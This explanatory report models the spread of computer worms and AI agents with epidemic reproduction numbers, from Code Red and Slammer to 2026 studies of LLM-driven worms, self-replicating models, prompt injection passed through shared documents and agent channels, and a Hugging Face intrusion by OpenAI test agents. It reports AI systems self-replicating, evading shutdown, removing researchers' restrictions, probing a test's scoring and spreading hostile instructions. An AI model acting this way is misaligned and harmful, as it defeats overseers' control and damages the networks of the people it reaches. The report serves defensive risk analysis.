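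This kind of detection relies on the many failed probes that random scanning produces. An attacker that already knows its targets' addresses, for instance from a list on a machine it has taken over, would make few failed attempts and could stay under the limit.

### The race between patching and spread

Because nobody can patch hundreds of thousands of machines during an outbreak that lasts hours, the coverage on the first day is what counts. Suppose that half of the hosts still vulnerable receive the patch every h days. Reaching a coverage of c then takes

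h × log₂(1/(1 − c))

days. For the 98.6% in the Code Red illustration, that is a little over six times h.

Recent patching is much slower than this would require. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as VPN gateways and firewalls, which attackers can reach directly from the internet. The median time to fix them was 32 days. If half of the remaining hosts were patched every 32 days, reaching 98.6% would take about 200 days. Even that is optimistic, since nearly half of the flaws were not fully fixed by the end of the year.

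At the same pace, coverage would reach 39% in the 23 days defenders had before Code Red's main outbreak, 72% in the 59 days before WannaCry, and about 98% in the six months before Slammer. None of these levels would bring an R of 72 below 1.

Attackers have also become quicker. Vlachos, Spinellis and Androutsellis-Theotokis (2009), in *Biological Aspects of Computer Virology*, cite the Witty worm, which exploited a flaw announced only the day before. VulnCheck, which tracks attacks on software flaws, reported in *State of Exploitation* (2025) that 32% of the flaws it added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day they were published. The list covers only the small minority of published flaws that are exploited, and few of the attacks were worms. Still, no computers are patched against such a flaw when the attacks begin, so defenders have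 to rely on removal, filtering and limits on connections.

Publishing a patch can help attackers as well as defenders. Vlachos and colleagues explain that attackers can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, which they can then try to exploit before defenders install the patch. Automatic updates get patches installed sooner, but they also make the update server a hub, and an attacker who compromised it could reach the many machines it updates.

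The last few per cent are the hardest to patch, partly because some owners do not know they have anything to patch. Code Red attacked web server software, but Moore, Shannon and claffy saw the number of infected machines rise sharply at about eight in the morning and fall in the evening, as people switched their computers on and off. They suspected that many were office PCs whose users did not know they were running a web server. Patching also varied widely between countries. By 14 August 2001, owners had patched 66% of the surveyed machines in the United Kingdom and 13% of those in China.

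The remaining machines are also hard to count. In the first half of August, about two million addresses sent out Code Red probes, but no more than 143,000 did so in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers regularly gave their customers new addresses, so one infected machine could appear as many. An error of this size in N would throw R off by the same factor.

### Monoculture and diversity

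A worm that depends on one flaw can infect only machines with that flaw, so R rises with the market share of the flawed software. Vlachos and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 95% of computers ran some version of Windows. Geer, Bace and colleagues (2003) had warned in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of one operating system was itself a danger, because it left most of the world's computers vulnerable to the same worms at the same time. Security researchers call such a population a monoculture, a term from farming. Geer and colleagues wanted governments and companies to use more varied software.

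If the vulnerable hosts in the Code Red example had been divided equally among four unrelated systems, and only one system had the flaw, N would have been 90,000 and the formula would have given an R of about 18. Critical coverage would have fallen from 98.6% to 94.5%. To get below the threshold through diversity alone, defenders would have needed 73 equally common systems with no shared flaws. Diversity also limits the damage, because with four systems even an uncontrolled outbreak could reach only a quarter of the hosts.

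Having few vulnerable hosts protects software much less against fast worms. Moore, Paxson and colleagues note that attackers used to have little interest in software with fewer than about 20,000 hosts on the internet, because random probes rarely found one. With 20,000 vulnerable hosts, an infected host sending 10 probes a second would take six hours to find another, but at Slammer's speed it would take less than a minute.

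An attacker can also use several flaws at once. Vlachos and colleagues observe that attacking several versions of Linux takes a worm's author considerable extra work, and this extra work is a large part of the protection that diversity offers. A worm that devised its own attacks could remove much of that work. Different products may also share a library, which makes them less diverse than they look.

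The main argument against diversity is its cost. Standard software saves the expense of adapting programs to several systems, and Vlachos and colleagues leave open whether the added security is worth losing that saving. Running several systems can also affect security directly, since a company with four has to follow four sets of patches and train its staff on each. If dividing the hosts among four systems made cleaning take four times as long, R would stay the same.

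Patch coverage matters in the same way. If a worm has an R of 72 on a network where every host runs the same unpatched system, patching 99% of the hosts lowers R to 0.7. If the hosts are split evenly among four systems and 90% are patched, a worm that attacks one of the systems has an R of 1.8. A well-maintained monoculture is therefore safer than a neglected mixture, as long as a patch exists. Before anyone has patched the flaw, R is 72 in the monoculture and 18 in the mixture, and a worm that takes hold can infect four times as many machines in the monoculture.

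## AI-driven spread from machine to machine

Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry each relied on a fixed attack, so patching the right flaw protected a machine completely. A worm driven by a language model can look for whatever weakness each machine has. In 2026 two research teams built such programs and let them spread in controlled tests. They measured success rates and times, which are inputs to R, but neither estimated R.

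### The adaptive worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that a team led from the University of Toronto built around a freely downloadable language model. The team released it 15 times, for seven days each, from one attacking machine into an isolated network of 33 hosts, made up of 25 Linux machines, four Windows machines and four small devices such as a printer and a camera. Nobody intervened after the launch. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 hosts and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The copies reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

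Guan and colleagues report that the worm's attempts to take control of a host had a 44% success rate, which is roughly the average of the rates for individual hosts. Over all 996 attempts in their results, the rate was 34%, because the worm tried the hard hosts more often than the easy ones. Once it controlled a host, it started a copy there 88% of the time.

Retries made up for many of these failures. The worm succeeded in all 15 attempts on the easiest host and in one of 54 on the hardest, so the hosts behaved like members of a population with leaky protection of very different strengths. The worm's expected share of the network was about 45% with a single attempt per host, but it made an average of two and controlled 70%.

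Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information about the flaws rather than discovering them itself. Such a worm can still act before most owners patch. Guan and colleagues note that attackers were exploiting one of these flaws within ten hours of its publication. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable hosts every 32 days, as in the Verizon figures, they would have patched less than 1% in those ten hours.

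The Toronto worm did not need rare attack tools either, because it exploited known flaws, careless configuration and reused passwords. By contrast, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* traces WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive worms of 2017, to an unusual event, the leak of exploits developed by the US National Security Agency.

Copies on ordinary machines need infected GPU machines to run the language model for them, so the GPU machines act as hubs, much as in the two-type matrix earlier. The main runs did not fully test this dependence, because although five hosts counted as GPU machines, every copy used a shared pool of GPUs outside the network. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues gave the worm administrator access to GPU machines, and it installed a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. It started a copy without its own model in 30 of 32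 attempts. They acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might have spread more slowly than theirs.

### What the test conditions favoured

Every host had at least one planted weakness that the worm could in principle exploit, and every host could reach every other. The network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or monitoring of individual machines. Guan and colleagues call this layout a worst case and expect that even basic division into separate zones would substantially limit the worm's reach. The experiment therefore measures how well the worm handles vulnerable machines but doesn't test its ability to find a few of them among many hardened ones.

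The worm also used a fairly small model and had no means of hiding, both of which held it back. The team has withheld the model's name and much of the design, for good reason, but this makes the results hard to check. The study had not yet passed peer review when Scientific American reported on it.

### Slow spread and the deadline for removal

The AI-driven worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. Slammer infected most of its hosts in ten minutes. Defenders of a company network would have had far more time to respond to the AI-driven worm, although faster hardware and more efficient models will shorten that time.

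How long defenders have to remove an infected machine depends on how fast it spreads the worm. The worm infected half of 33 hosts in five days, an average of 3.3 a day. Guan and colleagues report that growth was linear at first. If it was linear from the start, the first machine caused about 3.3 infections a day by itself, and defenders would have had to remove it within about seven hours to limit it to one new infection. The equivalent deadline for Code Red was 20 minutes. Once half the network was infected, the same 3.3 infections a day came from about 17 machines, or 0.2 each, so defenders would have had five days to remove each one.

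Epidemics normally speed up as more members become infectious, but growth in this experiment was linear, perhaps for two reasons. The worm probably infected the easiest hosts first, leaving harder ones for later copies. The pool of GPUs was also fixed and could serve only about ten requests at once for each run, so new copies added no computing power. A worm that captured GPUs as it spread would not face the second limit, and its growth could be closer to exponential.

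An accident showed how hard removal can be. In one run, the researchers mistakenly included a file of administrator passwords for the test network with the worm, so they left the run out of their results. The worm shared the passwords among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy they could find but missed one, which used the same passwords to infect the network again. If removal misses even one copy and the stolen passwords still work, the worm can start again with a better means of spreading than it first had.

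The worm also changed its surroundings and its own code without being told to. In two runs it set a copy to restart automatically after somebody stopped it, which lengthens the time until removal. Several times it edited its code to remove the researchers' restrictions. A cap on a machine's outgoing connections is therefore reliable only if equipment outside that machine, such as a network switch, enforces it. The researchers contained the experiment this way and report that the worm never got out.

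### Why every finished outbreak averages less than one

Guan and colleagues published diagrams showing which machine infected which. Calculating R from such a transmission tree by dividing the number of infections by the number of infected machines always gives a value below 1, which looks subcritical however fast the infection is spreading, because the machine that the researchers started with counts as infected but not as an infection. An average run had 21.4 infected machines and 20.4 infections, which gives 0.95.

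The calculation gives almost the same answer for any outbreak. Every infected machine except the first has exactly one infector, so a tree with n machines always contains n − 1 infections, and the average is

(n − 1)/n

Over a whole outbreak, the average number of machines infected by each infected machine is 0.95 if the outbreak reaches about 20 machines and 0.99999 if it reaches 100,000, whether R0 was 1.1 or 72. This average depends only on the outbreak's size. It is below one because it includes the last machines infected, which infect no others.

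R has to come from the early generations, before the infection runs short of targets. A crude way to estimate it is to assume that R stayed constant for the five generations of an average run and solve

R + R² + R³ + R⁴ + R⁵ = 20.4

which gives an R of about 1.5. The answer depends heavily on the number of generations. The same 20.4 infections would give about 1.8 over four generations and 1.3 over seven.

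But R did not stay constant, because the number of uninfected hosts kept falling. Suppose the five generations had 5, 7, 5, 2 and 1 infections, 20 in total. The crude method again gives an R of about 1.5, but the first machine infected five others, and the first six machines infected an average of two each. Real counts from the published diagrams would allow a similar calculation for each of the 15 runs.

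Even then the estimate would be rough. With 15 starting machines and a true average of 2, the standard error is about 0.4 if all machines spread the worm equally and 1.7 if the dispersion parameter k is 0.1. The starting machine is also unusual because it has the full seven days to spread the worm and begins when all the easy targets are still available.

If an epidemic infects 61.8% of a population, the formula for an epidemic's final size gives an R0 of 1.56, which agrees with the crude estimate only by coincidence. The formula assumes that infected members are eventually removed and that the epidemic has ended, but these machines stayed infected and the researchers stopped each run while copies were still active.

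### Why 1.5 says little about the internet

R on the internet could be much higher than 1.5, because the experiment limited how far the worm could spread. No machine could infect more than 33 others, however good its attacks were, and most had far fewer targets left by the time they were infected. Copies also reserved their targets so that no two would attack the same host. A machine infected on the sixth day had only one day to infect others, while a forgotten server on the internet might have a year.

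It could also be much lower, because most machines a worm meets there would have no weakness it could exploit. If one host in 20 were vulnerable, and the worm spent as long on each hardened host as on a vulnerable one, it would spread at a twentieth of the speed it would reach if every host were vulnerable. Code Red lost almost nothing when a probe failed, but an AI-driven worm may spend hours of GPU time on a hardened host before it gives up.

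### Copying a complete model

Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested a more demanding form of spread in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An AI agent had to break into a server and install a complete language model there, along with the software needed to run it as an agent. An attempt counted as successful if the newly installed model answered requests. Some models refused the task in many runs, so the table gives success rates with and without those runs.

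| Model | Release | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | – | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | – | 13% | 13% |
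| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% | 27% |

Claude improved mostly at copying rather than at breaking in. Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 runs but completed a copy in only two. Refusals offer limited protection when a model's weights are public, as with the Qwen models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they could not copy themselves and installed the largest Qwen model instead. The 81% rate so applies only to the first generation, and the next would spread at Qwen's lower rate. A forecast that used 81% for every generation would greatly overestimate the outbreak.

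Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. In runs that started from saved successes with the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19% on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, excluding refusals. The servers had different flaws, so the decline does not show that copies become weaker. An agent with a 19% success rate would have to attack about five suitable servers before it was removed to make one new copy on average. With a 6% success rate, it would have to attack about 17.

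In another test, the smallest Qwen model spread without human help from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but it can't be used to estimate R, because the researchers had set up exactly one next target for each machine. It also doesn't show how often chains succeed. At the 33% success rate in the table, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries.

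Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Palisade compares this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. In ten days an agent could make 240 one-hour attempts and, at a 6% success rate, about 14 copies. But it would have to find 240 servers, each with a usable flaw, a large enough GPU and a connection through which the agent could reach it. Palisade gave its agents the address of their target, and it considers finding such servers the most likely bottleneck outside the laboratory.

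### Earlier replication tests

Before 2026, researchers mostly tested the separate parts of replication. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers obtaining computing resources, copying out model weights, installing a model and keeping it running. According to Palisade, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. If tries are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten corresponds to only about a 7% chance on each try. Full replication also requires an agent to complete all the parts in sequence, which RepliBench did not test.

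Researchers at Fudan University in China tested complete copying much earlier. They gave two models ten trials each, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded in 50% of them and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in 90%, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to 32 AI systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, and 11 of them replicated. Some used models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. The researchers also observed systems planning to survive a shutdown command, which would lengthen the time until removal.

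The Fudan agents already had access to the place where they put the copy, so their success rates, like the 88% in the Toronto experiment, cover only the last step of an infection. Multiplying those rates by a number of contacts would give an R that is far too high.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review, compares two 2025 studies. It rates the Fudan study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. Neither showed an AI system continuing to replicate while it also had to acquire resources and evade detection. In the 2026 experiments, agents broke into machines and their copies made further copies, which fills part of this gap, but no defender was trying to stop them.

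### Objections from outside experts

Jamieson O'Reilly, a cybersecurity specialist, objected that Palisade had deliberately left flaws in its test machines, making them much easier to attack than a company's or a bank's network. The Croatian newspaper Večernji list relays this from the Guardian in *AI se prvi put uspio sam kopirati na druga računala u testu*. Both research teams accept the point. Guan and colleagues chose weaknesses from public lists of those that attackers use or that often occur, so each one is realistic, but it is unrealistic for every host in a network to have one. The measured success rates still apply to vulnerable machines, but R must be scaled down by an unknown factor for everything else.

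Other experts in the same article argue that security systems would detect the transfer of a model of about 100 gigabytes. Palisade's largest model is about 119 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Such a transfer would probably stand out on an ordinary office network, but less so in a data centre that runs AI models, where large transfers are routine. Those data centres are also where the suitable GPUs are. The Toronto worm weakens the objection further because its copies on ordinary machines do not contain the model.

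A newer experiment suggests that a worm might not need large GPUs either. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described a program that split itself among 15 Android TV boxes and used a little computing power from each. Owners rarely patch such devices, so the vulnerable population could be much larger than the number of GPU servers. But such a program needs 15 successful attacks before it can run, while Palisade's agents needed one.

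Detection of the Toronto worm remains untested. The worm left regular traces in network traffic and reused stolen passwords in a recognisable way, and monitoring software could look for both. Guan and colleagues respond that they chose not to make it hide, and that a real attacker could direct the same model to evade detection. Both arguments are plausible, and only an experiment with working monitoring could show how much detection shortens the time until removal.

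Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that some experts are less worried about runaway AI than about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks. This makes little difference to the threshold, because a worm with the same abilities has the same R whoever releases it. However, the number of separate outbreaks may depend a great deal on whether criminals, AI systems or both start them.

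The evidence on whether AI systems would start machine-to-machine spread by themselves is mixed. Palisade cites the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025. But SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a later Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents, each on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. The agents attacked one another with self-replicating software. The conflict between their goals was artificial, but Anthropic says it modelled the test on behaviour it had already seen in real use.

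### The missing measurement

None of these studies estimates R for an AI-driven worm on real networks. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* mentions a public simulator from Palisade that shows a worst case, but a simulator needs the missing numbers as inputs. The experiments supply some of them:

| Factor in R | In the experiments | Missing for real networks |
|---|---|---|
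| Hosts within reach | 33 for the Toronto worm, one preset target at a time for Palisade | How many hosts an infected machine can find and reach |
| Share of hosts with a usable weakness | All | The share on defended networks |
| Success against a vulnerable host | About 30% per attempt for the Toronto worm, 0% to 81% for Palisade's agents | Success while monitoring and firewalls are active |
| Time until removal | No removal during the main runs | How long infected machines stay active |

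The missing numbers affect R more than the known ones. Suppose an infected machine makes ten attempts a day, roughly the rate implied for the starting machine in Toronto. If 1% of hosts are vulnerable, 5% of attempts on vulnerable hosts succeed and removal takes two days, R is 0.01. If 20% are vulnerable, 30% of attempts on them succeed and removal takes 30 days, R is 18. Neither set of guesses is absurd, but the first puts R below the threshold of 1 and the second puts it above.

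Researchers could narrow this range without releasing a worm on the internet. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network, though not the worm. A team with approved access to both could harden a known share of the hosts, turn on monitoring, release the worm and clean infected machines after a fixed time, then repeat the test many times for each share hardened. The network would need far more than 33 hosts, so that the worm did not run out of targets in the first few generations. Comparing how many machines those generations infected at each share would show where R falls to 1 under the conditions of the test.

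## Spread among AI agents and through organisations

A worm has to break into each machine and start a program there, but a rogue AI may need to do neither to spread among AI agents that already read each other's messages and files. An instruction or a harmful plan can pass from agent to agent as ordinary text, and each agent that adopts it acts with its own model and permissions. The rogue AI's weights do not have to be copied. Copying the largest model in Palisade's tests meant sending 119 gigabytes, whereas a plan can fit into one message.

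### Rare origin and frequent adoption

Wu and colleagues at Zhuque Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, divide this kind of spread into three processes. An agent may come up with a harmful plan by itself during normal work. Other agents that encounter the plan may adopt it. An affected agent may recover, either by correcting itself or because somebody isolates or resets it.

If an agent has a probability p of starting a harmful plan at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one start in M decisions is

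1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With a p of one in a million, a million decisions give a 63% chance of a start, and ten million make it almost certain. Training that lowers p delays the first outbreak but does not slow it once it has begun, because p does not appear in the formula for R:

R = d × q

Here d is the average number of times an infected agent passes its plan to another agent before being removed, and q is the probability that the recipient adopts the plan and becomes a source too.

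Wu and colleagues studied adoption by giving several models 20 simulated office and technical tasks in three versions. In one version the task was harmless, in another somebody asked directly for a prohibited action, and in the third the model took over half-finished harmful work from another agent. They counted only prohibited actions that the model carried out itself.

| Model | Harm in normal tasks | Harm on direct request | Harm after exposure | Handoffs (d) at which R would reach 1 |
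|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 1.18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 1.82 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 2.5 |

The last column is one divided by the rate of harm after exposure. This calculation assumes that every agent that carried out the harmful action would also pass the plan on, which the benchmark did not test. The true values could be higher, because some agents may act on a plan without spreading it. They could also be lower, because the benchmark counts an agent as harmless if it passes on a plan but never carries it out. These are further reasons to heed Wu and colleagues' warning against taking R directly from a benchmark.

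The two GLM models refused most direct requests, but they carried out the same actions about three to four times as often when they inherited the actions as work in progress. Defenders who test agents only with direct requests would therefore overestimate how well the agents are hardened against each other.

The benchmark also ran each task only once, so it cannot show how rare spontaneous harm is. Wu and colleagues calculate that finding no harm in 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%. An absence of harm also doesn't prove that an agent recovered. When DeepSeek received only part of the harmful work, it did nothing prohibited in any of 60 trials, but it timed out in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved.

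Agents may also have contacts that nobody planned. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents on separate tasks. Two supposedly separate environments could exchange data under the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, but a direct connection failed under those of Harbor, a similar tool. Operators can check for such paths without knowing how the model will behave, and closing them lowers d.

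### Assistants that share documents

*Collective Loss of Control* tested one handoff at a time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* followed whole chains of handoffs in simulated groups of 30 people, each with an AI assistant that read and wrote files on request. The assistants could not message each other, so a harmful instruction could spread only through documents that people shared. Each model went through three runs, each starting with three poisoned documents.

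| Model | R for assistants infected early | Number of early infections | Dispersion parameter (k) | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 19 | Over 1,000 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.1 | 25 | 0.37 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 30 | 1.18 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 | 29 | 0.62 | 90–100% |

All four values of R are above 1, but they are rough estimates. One assistant that infected 19 others raised the value for Kimi-K2.6, which would otherwise be about 1.4. The small groups also limited R. In the DeepSeek runs, 29 of the 90 assistants caught the infection early, so they could not have infected more than about three others each. The researchers also fixed who shared documents with whom, in a way meant to keep outbreaks from dying out. A real office could have a much higher or lower R.

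Spread was uneven. Over all 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. This is partly because assistants infected late had little time to infect others. But even among those infected in the first 30 of more than 50 time steps, 43% infected nobody.

The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run. The superspreaders in this experiment were therefore hubs, which defenders can find in advance from records of who reads whose files. Well-connected assistants were not easier to infect, since among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones eventually caught the infection, compared with 92% of the rest.

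The documents kept the infection going. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. In another, an assistant read its poisoned document without adopting the instruction, but three others later read the document and adopted it. Those three and the assistants infected through them made up 25 of that run's 28 infections.

Herd immunity is weaker when infection spreads through shared documents. A hardened assistant does not copy the malicious instruction into the documents it writes, but the poisoned document it read stays in circulation and can infect the next reader. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that resetting an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak either, because another infected document can reinfect it. The paper infers this from how long documents kept infecting new readers. In one run, a chain of infections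 reached no new assistants for 23 time steps and then infected five more, so defenders who declared the outbreak over after 20 quiet steps would have been wrong.

These results depend on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the full instruction at each step. Without it, the instruction tended to get lost as assistants summarised and rewrote it. In a test without the service on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the instruction fully infected 21% of assistants and reached a second assistant in 30% of runs. With the service, the four main models had full infection rates of 32% to 73% in groups of similar size. Stopping assistants from sending files to unknown services would therefore probably lower R considerably, though perhaps not below 1.

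### Two values of R0 for the same worm

*AgentWorm* measured spread among agents on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents. The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five language models, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. The paper then projected these rates onto a population of 40,000 agents, and reported an R0 of 4.2 in one part of the paper and 21 to 32 in another. The two results measure different things, even though 4.2 and 32 both refer to MiniMax-M2.5.

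The value of 4.2 is five contacts multiplied by a success rate of 0.84. It is the number of new infections one infected agent causes per cycle of interactions, so it is a rate of growth. R0 should count all the infections an agent causes before removal. The values of 21 to 32 do this for an assumed removal rate of 5% per cycle, at which an infection lasts about 20 cycles.

Multiplying 4.2 by 20 gives 84, though, and not 32. The gap arises because *AgentWorm* converts both numbers into continuous rates before dividing them:

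ln(1 + 4.2) / −ln(1 − 0.05) = 1.65 / 0.051 = 32

The conversion treats infection as continuous, so in a population that grows by a factor of 5.2 in one cycle, some of the new infections come from agents infected earlier in that cycle. Each agent therefore has to cause fewer infections to produce the same growth.

This choice affects whether removal can contain the worm. Under the continuous formula, operators could contain it by cleaning about four fifths of infected agents per cycle, but only if they also caught agents infected during that cycle. If every agent completes a full cycle of contacts before operators clean it, it infects 4.2 others, and cleaning it afterwards cannot bring R below 4.2.

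An R0 of 32 or 84 also requires new contacts in every cycle. If an agent always deals with the same five others and caught the infection from one of them, it can infect at most four more, not counting reinfections. The number of contacts therefore matters more than the choice of formula. In *AgentWorm*'s projection, the infection dies out if, in each cycle, every agent has one contact and operators clean half of the infected agents.

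The figure of 4.2 is too low in one respect, because a trial counted as successful only if the infected agent also carried out a harmful task, which spread does not require. With Kimi-K2.5, 40% of trials succeeded by this measure, but the agent passed the worm on in 55%, which gives 2.75 new infections per cycle instead of 2.

Some defences widen this difference between harm and spread. Restricting which commands agents could run stopped the harmful tasks completely, but the share of agents that passed on the worm fell only from 76% to 70%. *AgentWorm* calls such agents asymptomatic carriers. Safety instructions written into the agents' settings lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Isolating the agents' tools, so that changes to their settings did not last, stopped the attack in every trial. None of the 82 usable public configuration files that the researchers found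 had this isolation switched on.

The trials also help show whether an agent's resistance is leaky. The worm could try each agent up to three times. With GLM-5, 48% of first attempts succeeded, so three independent attempts would have raised the success rate to 86%, but it reached only 56%. With MiniMax-M2.5, the rate rose from 62% to 84%, short of the expected 95%. Retries helped less than they would against purely leaky protection, which suggests that an agent that resists once is more likely to resist again. Differences between the types of attack in the trials may explain part of the shortfall.

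### Resistance and the number of readers

A message in a group channel can reach many agents at once. If n agents read it and each adopts the plan with probability p, then R is n × p, and the largest number of readers that keeps R at or below 1 is 1/p:

| Probability of adoption per reader | Most readers with R at or below 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) apply a branching model to agents in finance and other fields. Using published attack success rates, they find that one compromised agent can start an outbreak through a channel with only ten readers. This holds even for the leading model that did best on LivePI, a test of resistance to instructions hidden in outside content. In the simple formula above, ten readers are enough if more than one in ten exposures succeeds.

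If agents were ten times as resistant, a channel could have ten times as many readers without increasing the spread. A company that then moved its agents from a channel with ten readers to one with 200 would see more spread than before. Companies can limit the number of readers today, whereas better resistance depends on progress in training. But such limits would make groups of agents less useful, because their usefulness comes from large shared channels.

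Agents can fail together even if none of them infects another. Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market in which hundreds of AI trading agents read the same fake headline. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, because they all sold their whole positions within a few minutes. No agent had to pass anything on, so hardening agents against each other's messages would not have helped. When the agents made their decisions at different intervals, which spread out the sales, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. The threshold here is the number of agents that act at about the same time, which R does not measure.

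### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 were taking part in a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR reported in August that the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. The roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised board still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks.

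They also describe a separate episode on a public wiki called DSEWiki, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems wrote about 18,000 posts. In some of these, the agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used a public wiki as a message board, so the board in the Hugging Face incident was not the only one.

Epidemiologists distinguish outbreaks in which people infect each other from those in which many people fall ill from one source, such as a contaminated well. A shared board is closer to the second kind, but it combines the two, because each new recruit can add posts that recruit others.

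On a board, R depends on how many posts an infected agent writes, how many agents read each post, and how often reading a post leads an agent to join the attack. The agents produced an average of 58 messages and files each. Suppose one in ten of these promoted the attack and 100 agents read each of those. R would then exceed 1 if more than about one reading in 580 led an agent to join. The two assumptions are invented, but the calculation shows that a busy board can sustain an outbreak even among agents that almost always resist.

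Removing agents is also less effective than it would be if they passed the plan directly from one to another, because a post can keep drawing in new agents after its author has been shut down, much like the infected documents in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. But defenders can close the board, which cuts every link that runs through it. If the same agents had spread the plan in private messages, defenders would have had to find and cut hundreds of separate links.

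A board also makes R harder to measure. An agent that joined after reading 50 posts by 30 authors has no single infector, so investigators cannot draw a transmission tree. The formula for an epidemic's final size gives an R0 of 1.5 for 700 infections among 1,200 agents, but it would give the same figure if all 700 had come up with the attack independently. To estimate the board's contribution, investigators could compare agents that had read posts about the attack with agents at the same stage of the same task that had not. If both groups joined equally often, the board probably did little to spread the plan, though it may still have helped the agents to coordinate.

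### Suppliers as hubs

Many companies download AI models from Hugging Face, which makes it a hub. An attacker that wanted to spread could have tried to use its access to Hugging Face to reach those companies.

In August 2025, attackers reached other companies through a compromised supplier, the American sales software company Salesloft. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) reported that between 8 and 18 August they used stolen access tokens for Drift, Salesloft's chat product, to enter customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. They searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told reporters that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

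As far as is publicly known, most of these organisations lost data without becoming a source of further attacks, so not all of them would count as infections. But the attackers could have used the stolen passwords and keys to reach other organisations. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that it found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. This removed the links that an attacker could have used next.

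Whether supplier compromises can sustain an outbreak depends on the way back from customers to suppliers. Suppose that each compromised supplier infects 700 customers and that each infected customer infects an average of b further suppliers of the same size. If there are no other routes, the next-generation matrix gives

R = √(700 × b)

R reaches 1 when b is 1/700, meaning that one infected customer in 700 leads the attacker to another such supplier. If one in a hundred does, R is 2.6 and the number of infected suppliers grows sevenfold with every round trip from suppliers to customers and back. Such a path is realistic because software companies are customers of other software companies. In 2023 Mandiant traced a breach of 3CX, which makes phone software, to a compromised program from another supplier, Trading Technologies. Mandiant called it the first case it had seen of one software supply-chain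 attack leading to another.

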